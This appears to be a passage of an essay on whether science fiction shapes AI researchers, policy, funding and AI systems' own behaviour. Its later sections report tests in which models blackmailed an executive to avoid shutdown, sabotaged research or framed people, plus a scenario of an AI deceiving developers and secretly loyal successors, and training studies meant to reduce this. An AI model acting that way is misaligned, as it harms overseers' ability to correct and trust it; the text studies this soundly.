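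In July 2022 Stanway put up a poster at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting and invited people to place a sticker on a chart. One axis ran from "loathe" to "love" for science fiction, and the other from "indifferent" to "influenced" for its effect on their career or life choices. Of the 239 stickers, 223 (93%) were on the "love" side and 164 (69%) on the "influenced" side. Six people disliked science fiction but said it had influenced them. Stanway suggests that they may have become scientists out of frustration with how fiction portrayed science, or may have come to dislike the genre as they learned more physics.

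The 69% is probably too high for astronomers in general. The poster was about science fiction, so fans had more reason to stop and read it, and only 37% of those attending in person left a sticker. People could also see where others had put theirs. Stanway thinks most of the rest didn't notice the poster among about 180 others, which is plausible but untested.

Even an accurate figure would not show that the stories caused the careers. Several of the Warwick astronomers said they were interested in science before science fiction, and some said real events such as the Moon landings had affected them more. That fits a selection effect, in which a love of planets leads people to both the novels and the career. The survey also included only people who were already in the field. To estimate an effect, a researcher would have to ask teenagers what they read and then wait to see which became astronomers.

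Survey results also depend on what people are asked. Stanway cites a 2019 survey of 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, in which at least 75% of those who answered said the series had no impact on their career or education. The survey covered a single series, and only about a third of the participants worked in science. But it shows that people can be interested in a science-fiction series and still say it didn't affect their careers.

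Fiction could influence AI researchers more than it influences astronomers, because more stories depict the exact thing they study. But its influence could also be weaker, because AI also attracts people from mathematics, psychology and business who may have come for the salary.

### What engineers and founders say about themselves

Famous engineers' accounts are vivid, but many describe a resemblance between a story and the engineer's work that someone noticed afterwards. To show that a story influenced a decision, an account has to connect the story to something the engineer then did, and even then, the engineer might have done it anyway.

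The robot builder Joseph Engelberger credited Asimov with his fascination with robots. Asimov may therefore have helped persuade him, as a businessman, to go into robotics and back George Devol's programmable mechanical arm. Engelberger's account is weaker evidence that Asimov influenced the arm's design. Devol had applied for a patent on it in 1954, before the two met, and the machine they sold to car factories looked nothing like Asimov's robots.

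In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco reports that robot designers frequently name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films as prime sources of inspiration for how their robots look and behave. Research also influences fiction. In one of her examples, the inflatable robot nurse in *Big Hero 6* owes its soft body to a research project that the film's director saw at Carnegie Mellon.

The gesture-controlled computer in Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002) has a similar history. John Underkoffler, an engineer who had worked on such interfaces at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the film-makers. He later built a working version and demonstrated it in 2010. The film probably helped him sell the idea, but he had the idea before the film was made.

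Most of the essays in *HAL's Legacy* (1997), edited by the computer scientist David Stork, compare the abilities of HAL, the computer in *2001*, with what computers could do in the 1990s. For example, Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, analyses the chess game HAL plays against an astronaut. The book is often taken as evidence that the film shaped AI research, but comparisons made decades later don't show that. Programmers were already working on chess and speech in the 1950s, so the film did not set those goals, though it may have made them more attractive by combining them in one machine. The song HAL sings as it is shut down, "Daisy Bell", also came from engineers, since Arthur C. Clarke had heard a computer sing it at Bell Labs in the early 1960s.

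The case for influence is stronger with voice assistants. Amazon executives have repeatedly said that the *Star Trek* computer inspired the Echo speaker and its assistant, Alexa. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, said in 2013 that he had dreamed of building that computer since he was a boy in India. Such remarks are good publicity for people with something to sell, but they describe an aim and not just a resemblance. At least one small product decision clearly came from the series. In 2017 Amazon let Echo owners address the device as "Computer", as the crew do in *Star Trek*. It is harder to say whether Amazon would have built a talking speaker without *Star Trek*, since speech recognition was improving quickly and Amazon's competitors were working on assistants too.

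Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the single word "her" on 13 May 2024, the day his company demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. By itself, the post is only a comparison made after the product existed. A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voices the operating system in the film *Her*, said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to be a voice of ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI replied that, before contacting Johansson, it had cast a different actress for the voice that people thought resembled hers. The request is better evidence than the post because it suggests that the film influenced whom Altman wanted to hire, but it doesn't show that the film led OpenAI to make ChatGPT talk.

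Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took the opposite approach in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He advised people who write about the benefits of AI to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds and space exploration, because it makes readers take the claims less seriously. His advice was about how to write, not what to build. He did not avoid fiction altogether, since he took his title from a poem about benevolent machines and ended by discussing one of Banks's novels.

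Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rarely as clear-cut as they seem. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine in 1945, although people often say he invented it in a story. Dillon also describes a clearer case, in which the space elevator in Clarke's fiction inspired Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher who advised Kubrick. Minsky worked unsuccessfully for six months with a team at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on a pulley that would lift objects into space. A story did change what a leading AI researcher worked on, but the work wasn't about AI, and engineers had proposed space elevators before Clarke wrote about one.

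McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, quotes the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined AI as an attempt to get computers to "behave the way they do in the movies". McCarty thinks Levesque meant it seriously. If so, the definition describes the field's goal quite well, but people might share that goal without having got it from films, since talking to a machine is an obvious thing to want.

### When a risk sounds like a film

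Amodei's worry about baggage applies at least as much to warnings about AI as to promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible dangers from AI, ends its discussion of expert estimates by arguing that the scenarios deserve serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction". Its authors evidently expect some readers to dismiss the scenarios because they sound like science fiction.

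In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked what they saw as the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AI will become conscious "and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another, commenting on a text about AI risk that Field had asked participants to read, objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

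The experts' beliefs resembled the two pictures in fiction. Those who held what Field calls the "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and they also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those who held the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to believe that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to worry about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, so the experts don't divide neatly into two groups. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge.

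Field suggests that films may help explain the scepticism. Public discussion often presents a cartoonish version of the risk, such as *The Terminator*, while few experts know the technical arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. The AI wouldn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of the idea, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

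That correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so it is too weak to show that most scepticism comes from ignorance. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field didn't ask about films, so his account of them is a reasonable guess supported by a couple of free-text answers.

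He also tested whether reading would change experts' minds. Each person read one of four texts, among them an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario about the near future and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, about 22 per text, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference between the texts.

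Some sceptics use a film to label a view they reject on other grounds. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that humans want to survive and dominate others because we evolved as social animals, and that a machine that never had to evolve would not want these things unless someone built it that way. Instrumental convergence is a direct reply to this argument, because it gives a machine a reason to protect itself without any evolved instinct, and it doesn't depend on the film either.

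It is a mistake to dismiss a risk merely because it resembles a film. Screenwriters choose exciting plots, so the popularity of robot uprisings on screen is not evidence for or against a real one. The resemblance can still be a good reason to check whether a scenario seems likely only because it is familiar.

Other people took the risks of AI seriously after reading science fiction, though the route was not always direct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue full-time that advanced AI could kill everyone, has written that he decided what to do with his life as a teenager, when he read a collection of stories by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. He was convinced by Vinge's comment about the difficulty of imagining minds greater than our own, rather than by any of the plots. At first he wanted to build such a mind as soon as possible, and he decided only some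 years later that it would be dangerous. Reading Vinge seems to have interested him in the subject, but he came to fear AI by thinking about it afterwards.

### What AI researchers now believe about the risk

According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the question of whether AI could cause human extinction, once marginal, is now part of mainstream scientific and policy debate. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many think extinction is possible but few consider it their main worry.

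The largest set of probability estimates comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the peer-reviewed report of a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

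Critics doubt that the people who answered the survey are typical. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation, and she speculated that junior people and those keen to be heard are more likely to reply. The survey's leader responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

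An even larger survey, carried out by a team at University College London (UCL) in summer 2024, gave a calmer impression. The team first reported it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and it had 4,260 respondents, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wanted to know whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflect what researchers think. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that on the whole they are not concerned about an existential threat. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

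The two surveys are easier to reconcile than they appear from the headlines. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL question allowed only one answer, so we can't tell how many people had extinction as their second worry. Both surveys are also getting old. The UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and researchers may have changed their minds since.

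None of this shows whether fiction made researchers more or less worried. None of Field's published questions were about books or films, and neither of the larger surveys seems to have related people's views on risk to what they read or watch. With one extra question about science fiction, a survey of more than 4,000 people could reliably detect a correlation as small as 0.05 between reading it and views on risk. Asking whether they had read it before they entered the field would help show whether the reading or the views came first.

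## Does fiction sway those who fund and regulate AI?

Politicians often mention films when they talk about AI, and at least one film, *WarGames* (1983), set off a chain of events that ended in a presidential directive. The directive dealt with people breaking into computers rather than with disobedient machines. In later cases, officials had usually started work on a policy before anyone brought up a story. The evidence about funding is weaker. Britain's cuts to AI research in the 1970s followed scientists' promises, and nobody seems to have traced those promises to fiction.

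Politicians who cite a film show only that they know it or expect their audience to know it. We can say the film influenced them only if we have some reason to think they would have decided later or differently without it.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a military computer by mistake and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer, which controls America's missiles, can't tell the game from a real war and nearly launches them. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* recounts that a few days later, on 8 June 1983, he retold the plot to cabinet members and congressmen.

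According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials wrote memos and studies, and 15 months after asking the question Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified policy on protecting government computers and communications.

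This is better evidence than most stories about influential films because it connects the film to a question, the question to an answer, and the answer to a document. But the many retellings add little support, since New America, MEL Magazine and the Modern War Institute at West Point all rely on Kaplan.

The White House would probably have issued the directive without the film, though perhaps later. The stated reason in *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) is that advances in microelectronics were merging telephone and computer systems and creating new security problems. A related White House paper refers to a "hostile intelligence threat", meaning foreign spies. The directive doesn't mention the film, which proves little because national security directives wouldn't be expected to mention films. But the concern was older than the film.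 President Jimmy Carter had issued a policy on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981.

Congress was also pressing for action. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, later compared that report with the directive. The pressure from Congress had some connection to *WarGames*, because the subcommittee had shown a clip from the film at a hearing in September 1983. By then real teenage hackers were also a concern, because a group from Milwaukee had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

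The CIA's archive holds what looks like a White House draft of the directive, catalogued under 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had 12 pages ready within three months of Reagan's question. Either they worked unusually fast because of the question, or they already had much of the text.

The film's warning also came from an expert. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had written about the vulnerability of shared computers in 1967. His warning reached the president through the film 16 years later. The film quite likely got Reagan's attention when technical papers had not, but it is much less likely that it alerted his officials to a problem they didn't know about.

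*WarGames* features both a dangerous AI and a hacker, but Reagan asked about the hacker. The policy that followed, NSDD-145, contains no rule about how much control over weapons people may give a computer. It therefore has little to do with MEL Magazine's suggestion that we can thank Broderick for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

The directive's consequences concerned who controls information. It gave the National Security Agency, a military spy agency, a leading role in protecting government computers. In October 1986, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended protection to information that wasn't secret. Many members of Congress disliked having a spy agency oversee civilian data. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, even though GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) had found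 that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The act gave a civilian agency responsibility for unclassified federal systems.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose civil law rules for robots. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as evidence that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. Members adopted it by more than three votes to one (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017).

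The resolution also cites Asimov's laws, which robots obey in his fiction. Parliament said that the laws must instead be directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code.

The literary opening, which critics found easy to mock, is poor evidence of what inspired Parliament. A commentator in SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), written for technology lawyers, couldn't tell which century the inspiration had come from. The European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics* explains that the legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, which delivered its draft in May 2016. Its members wanted to deal with the legal and ethical questions that new machines raised. The centre-right EPP Group's *AI* (2017) likewise discussed robots already used in medicine and the car industry, liability for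 damage, and innovation. Concerns such as liability can arise without any influence from fiction.

Fiction may have had more influence on the proposal to make robots "electronic persons". Parliament asked the Commission to consider this status, in the long run, for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for any damage they caused. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the proposal was based on an overestimate of real robots' abilities and a perception of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational news.

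They may have been right about the overestimate, but that doesn't show what caused it. Lawyers have long treated companies as legal persons, so that someone can sue the company instead of every shareholder, and extending this to a robot doesn't require a belief that the robot has a mind. An equally good explanation is that it would shield manufacturers, since whoever sold the robot would benefit if the robot had to pay for its own mistakes.

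In any case, the EU did not adopt the proposal. According to The Parliament Magazine, a response to Parliament's request pointed out that existing EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI mainly by how risky its use is, and the EU's product liability rules, revised the same year, cover software, but neither law makes robots legal persons.

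### Biden and the rogue AI

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Reed told the Associated Press about the screening. Reed said that even if Biden hadn't been worried about AI beforehand, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film (Fortune, 2023).

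Two days later, Fortune wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is a stronger claim than Reed made. Reed's sentence suggests that Biden was already concerned, and IT Brew (2023) reported him as saying that the concern had been building for months. Biden was particularly bothered by voice cloning and AI-generated images of himself.

The order of events also makes a large effect unlikely. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023) includes a photograph of Biden meeting his science advisers about AI in April, before the film opened in July. The film took up less than three hours of his time, whereas, according to Fortune, his science council and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before officials drafted the order, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners at several more.

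The order also doesn't look like a response to the Entity in particular, since it covered privacy, jobs and consumer protection as well as requiring companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. The film might have added some urgency, but Reed is the only witness, and an aide talking to a reporter has reason to include a good anecdote. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

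Some officials use a film only as a label. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the debate over weapons that choose their own targets the "Terminator conundrum". The Pentagon had already adopted a policy on such weapons in November 2012. The label may not have affected the public much either, since the phrase "killer robots" made no difference in Young and Carpenter's survey.

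### Promises, money and the Lighthill report

Fiction might sway funders more than regulators, because funders have to imagine something that doesn't exist yet. David Kirby, who studies science in films, calls working inventions on screen "diegetic prototypes" because they exist only inside the story. They have an advantage over real prototypes, which can break down during demonstrations. A film can show a device that works and that people want, without mentioning what it cost to develop.

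An engineer who promises the *Star Trek* computer can therefore explain the goal to a funder in three words. But the funder will then judge the result against that computer. Suppose after five years the engineer has a program that answers questions about train timetables. This could be a real advance, but the funder might still be disappointed, having paid for a computer that can talk about anything. If enough funders feel this way, money becomes scarce even for researchers who promised only a timetable program.

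This is how promises modelled on fiction could attract money and then drive it away. In the most famous disappointment in British AI, the explanation fits the loss of money much better than it fits how the money was attracted.

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. In his report, published the next year, he divided the subject into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category, mainly robot building, that was supposed to connect the two. He thought the first two had value but saw little in the third. Its programs could handle small artificial problems, such as moving blocks on a table, but the number of possibilities to search grew explosively as the problems became more realistic.

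If a robot can choose between ten actions at each step, a three-step plan has 1,000 possible sequences and a ten-step plan has 10 billion. A program that solves the three-step problem by trying every sequence will not help with the ten-step one.

The Council then cut its support for AI, leaving substantial research at only a few universities. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, which had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car, was among those that lost support. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

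In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Lighthill said respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. These claims resemble science fiction, but the scientists presented them as conclusions from their own work. The film *2001* can't have inspired the chess prediction, since it came out 11 years later.

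Lighthill did speculate about why people wanted to build robots. He suggested that some researchers were catering to the public's fondness for them, and that male scientists might be compensating for their inability to give birth. This doesn't show that a story persuaded the Council to spend money, or that anyone there was disappointed because Freddy fell short of fictional robots.

Fiction isn't needed to explain the cuts either. Lighthill's technical criticism was serious even if he overstated it, and American funding also tightened in the early 1970s, partly because Congress had told the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct military purpose.

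### Investors, founders and *Black Mirror*

Private investors can follow their tastes more freely than a research council can. In 2026 Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland that he had co-founded OpenAI because he wanted "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like *Star Trek*" instead of James Cameron's *Terminator* (Gupta, 2026, *What is the future of AI?*). Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, so if his account is accurate, the two fictions helped determine where that money went.

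He had an interest in saying so, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, and having had a noble motive for founding it helped his case. But he had already made the comparison in June 2014, a year and a half before OpenAI's launch, when he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on the technology and mentioned *The Terminator* as an example of what could go wrong.

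The comparison was therefore not made in hindsight, but the film may have been only a convenient illustration. Musk was also reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that summer, and he worried about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind. With those worries and that much money, he might well have started a rival laboratory even if he had never seen *Star Trek* or *The Terminator*.

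Mark Zuckerberg made a more expensive bet on an idea from fiction, although it concerned virtual worlds more than AI. As Gupta notes, he renamed Facebook after the metaverse, a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. The company's metaverse division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. But Facebook had bought the virtual-reality company Oculus in 2014, seven years before the name change, so the business plan was already under way.

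We can't infer what ordinary companies do from anecdotes about billionaires. Gupta also reports research in which themes from the television series *Black Mirror* "tracked with later patents". This is probably *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development* (Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues, 2024), which compared Twitter activity and patent filings before and after episodes first aired.

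The idea behind the study is that companies can gauge demand from public reaction to *Black Mirror*, not that engineers copy the show. A company considering an unfamiliar product doesn't know whether anyone will want it. If an episode features something similar and thousands of people discuss it online, the company gets a free but rough market survey. It might then invest more or drop the idea.

Messeni Petruzzelli and colleagues found that discussion of the technology changed significantly after the episode in most cases. The average number of related patents filed per day changed significantly in only some cases. They think a change in filings can reflect a real change in what companies develop.

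*Black Mirror* could have influenced the filings, but there are other explanations. The series' writers choose technologies that are already in the news, so filings may have been about to rise anyway. A comparison with similar technologies that the series didn't feature would help test this. Companies also need months or years to get from an idea to a patent application, so a quick change after an episode is hard to attribute to it. And if researchers test 20 technologies for a change at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect one significant result by chance. For now, the study is weak evidence that the series affects what companies spend money on, and we can't tell from it whether hostile machines encourage or discourage investment.

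### *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story

Some people who want to influence officials now write the stories themselves. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes the next few years month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their latest system is misaligned and has been deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that stays under human control, but only a small group of people controls it.

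*AI 2027* has the plot of a rebellious-agent film, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered it as a plausible course for the real world. They published supplements explaining their estimates of computing power, security and the speed of progress, so other people could check their reasoning in a way they can't with *The Terminator*, whose makers didn't present it as a forecast. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind the timeline, and Kokotajlo's team accepted some of the criticisms.

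The form still shares a disadvantage with novels. A detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, even though every extra detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the mistake with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one. The invasion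 made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause.

Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake with its dates. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of such powerful AI was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it later. A forecaster can show a range of dates in a table, but a story has to happen in a particular year, and people remember the year in the title.

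In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

His answer matches the dilemma in the story, but American officials had already been talking about an AI race with China for years. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan that aimed to win that race and remove regulations, which was not what the authors wanted. Vance may have taken the story's warning seriously and still thought that slowing down was too dangerous, since the story also includes a Chinese rival, which gives readers a reason to hurry.

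## Can stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of text that include novels, film summaries and probably scenarios such as *AI 2027*. Stories about hostile AI might therefore affect AI systems directly, whether or not they influence human readers. Experiments published in 2026 show that text about AI can change how a model behaves in tests, and adding text about well-behaved AI can improve its behaviour. It is much less clear that science fiction made some models behave badly in the first place.

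### How a model could continue a plot

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. To predict well, it must learn how stories usually go. If a passage describes astronauts planning to disconnect their ship's computer, the model should account for the possibility that the computer resists. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a helpful assistant, for instance by rewarding good answers.

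Post-training can't cover every situation, so in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on pretraining and continue the text as a typical fictional AI would. It can do this without hating anyone or wanting to survive. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the result self-fulfilling misalignment, because descriptions of AI behaving badly help cause that behaviour.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless demonstration in which researchers trained a model on sentences saying that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. Alexander Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably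 real.

### The blackmail test

The idea became widely known because of a test that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ran on 16 leading models in 2025. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

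We can infer little about ordinary use from these figures. The testers had given the models a goal, a threat and a means of blackmail, and Fortune (2025) reported their view that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. The scenario was also deliberately dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". The test resembles a short thriller, so a model that tends to continue familiar plots may be continuing one here.

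### What Anthropic measured

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) reported how Anthropic had tried to fix the problem. They mostly experimented on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the company published the blackmail test after both had finished pretraining, so neither could have learned about it during pretraining.

The first four rows below show the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last row shows the rate of blackmail alone, from a separate experiment with a different starting point.

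| Added training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, plus stories about good AI | 65% | 19% |

Examples of the right behaviour did little unless they included reasons. The advice worked as well as the larger set of examples with about 1/28 as much text, even though it features a human facing the dilemma and an AI that only comments.

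A model wrote the stories, which were openly fictional and featured an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm while the narration explains its thinking. None specifically targeted blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents made bad behaviour 1.3 to 3 times rarer than it was with the documents alone.

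That is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike their plots. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters, and they say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Testing stories about kind and ethical people would help show whether the hero has to be an AI.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for a general audience, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The stories can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and it changed several parts of the training for later models.

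### What Anthropic inferred

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Anthropic's post-training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and so hadn't prepared Claude to act on its own with tools such as email. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

Anthropic was less cautious on social media. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, it said the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Internet text includes much more than fiction, but Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), mentioned only science fiction.

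In a research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Post-training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character. This supports the idea that the model falls back on another character when it isn't playing Claude, but the test doesn't show which one. It could be a film robot or an unscrupulous human employee.

The success of the stories doesn't settle why Claude blackmailed people either. Advice about ethical dilemmas worked too, and nobody would take that as evidence that a shortage of advice online caused the blackmail.

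Another explanation doesn't need fiction. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that shutting it down would end its ability to serve them. This argument is known as instrumental convergence, and a model could work it out without having learned from robot stories. However, a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why it acted, and the model may have picked up the argument from text about AI.

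### Changing the text from the start

A better way to test for a causal effect is to change the text a model learns from in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative mentions of characters such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

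The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a tricky situation, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. There were two sets of questions, and the artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first set but not the second.

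| Text in training | Bad option, scenarios covered | Bad option, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples did little. A model guessing between two options would choose the bad one about half the time, so 51% doesn't indicate a preference for bad behaviour. But when the researchers added bad examples only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the bad option 74% of the time on the first set of questions, which guessing can't explain.

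The filtered model comes closest to testing whether existing text about AI does harm, and the result suggests it does. But the filter removed news, research and fiction together, about 9% of the pretraining text, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from stories. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Another run might have given somewhat different results.

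Post-training weakened the effects but didn't remove them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, removing every example of badly behaved AI from the training text could be a mistake.

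The researchers tested fiction separately by rewriting out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the artificial documents, which were mostly short, direct accounts of how an AI behaves in high-stakes situations. Much of a novel describes scenery and other characters, and the documents also resembled the test questions far more closely.

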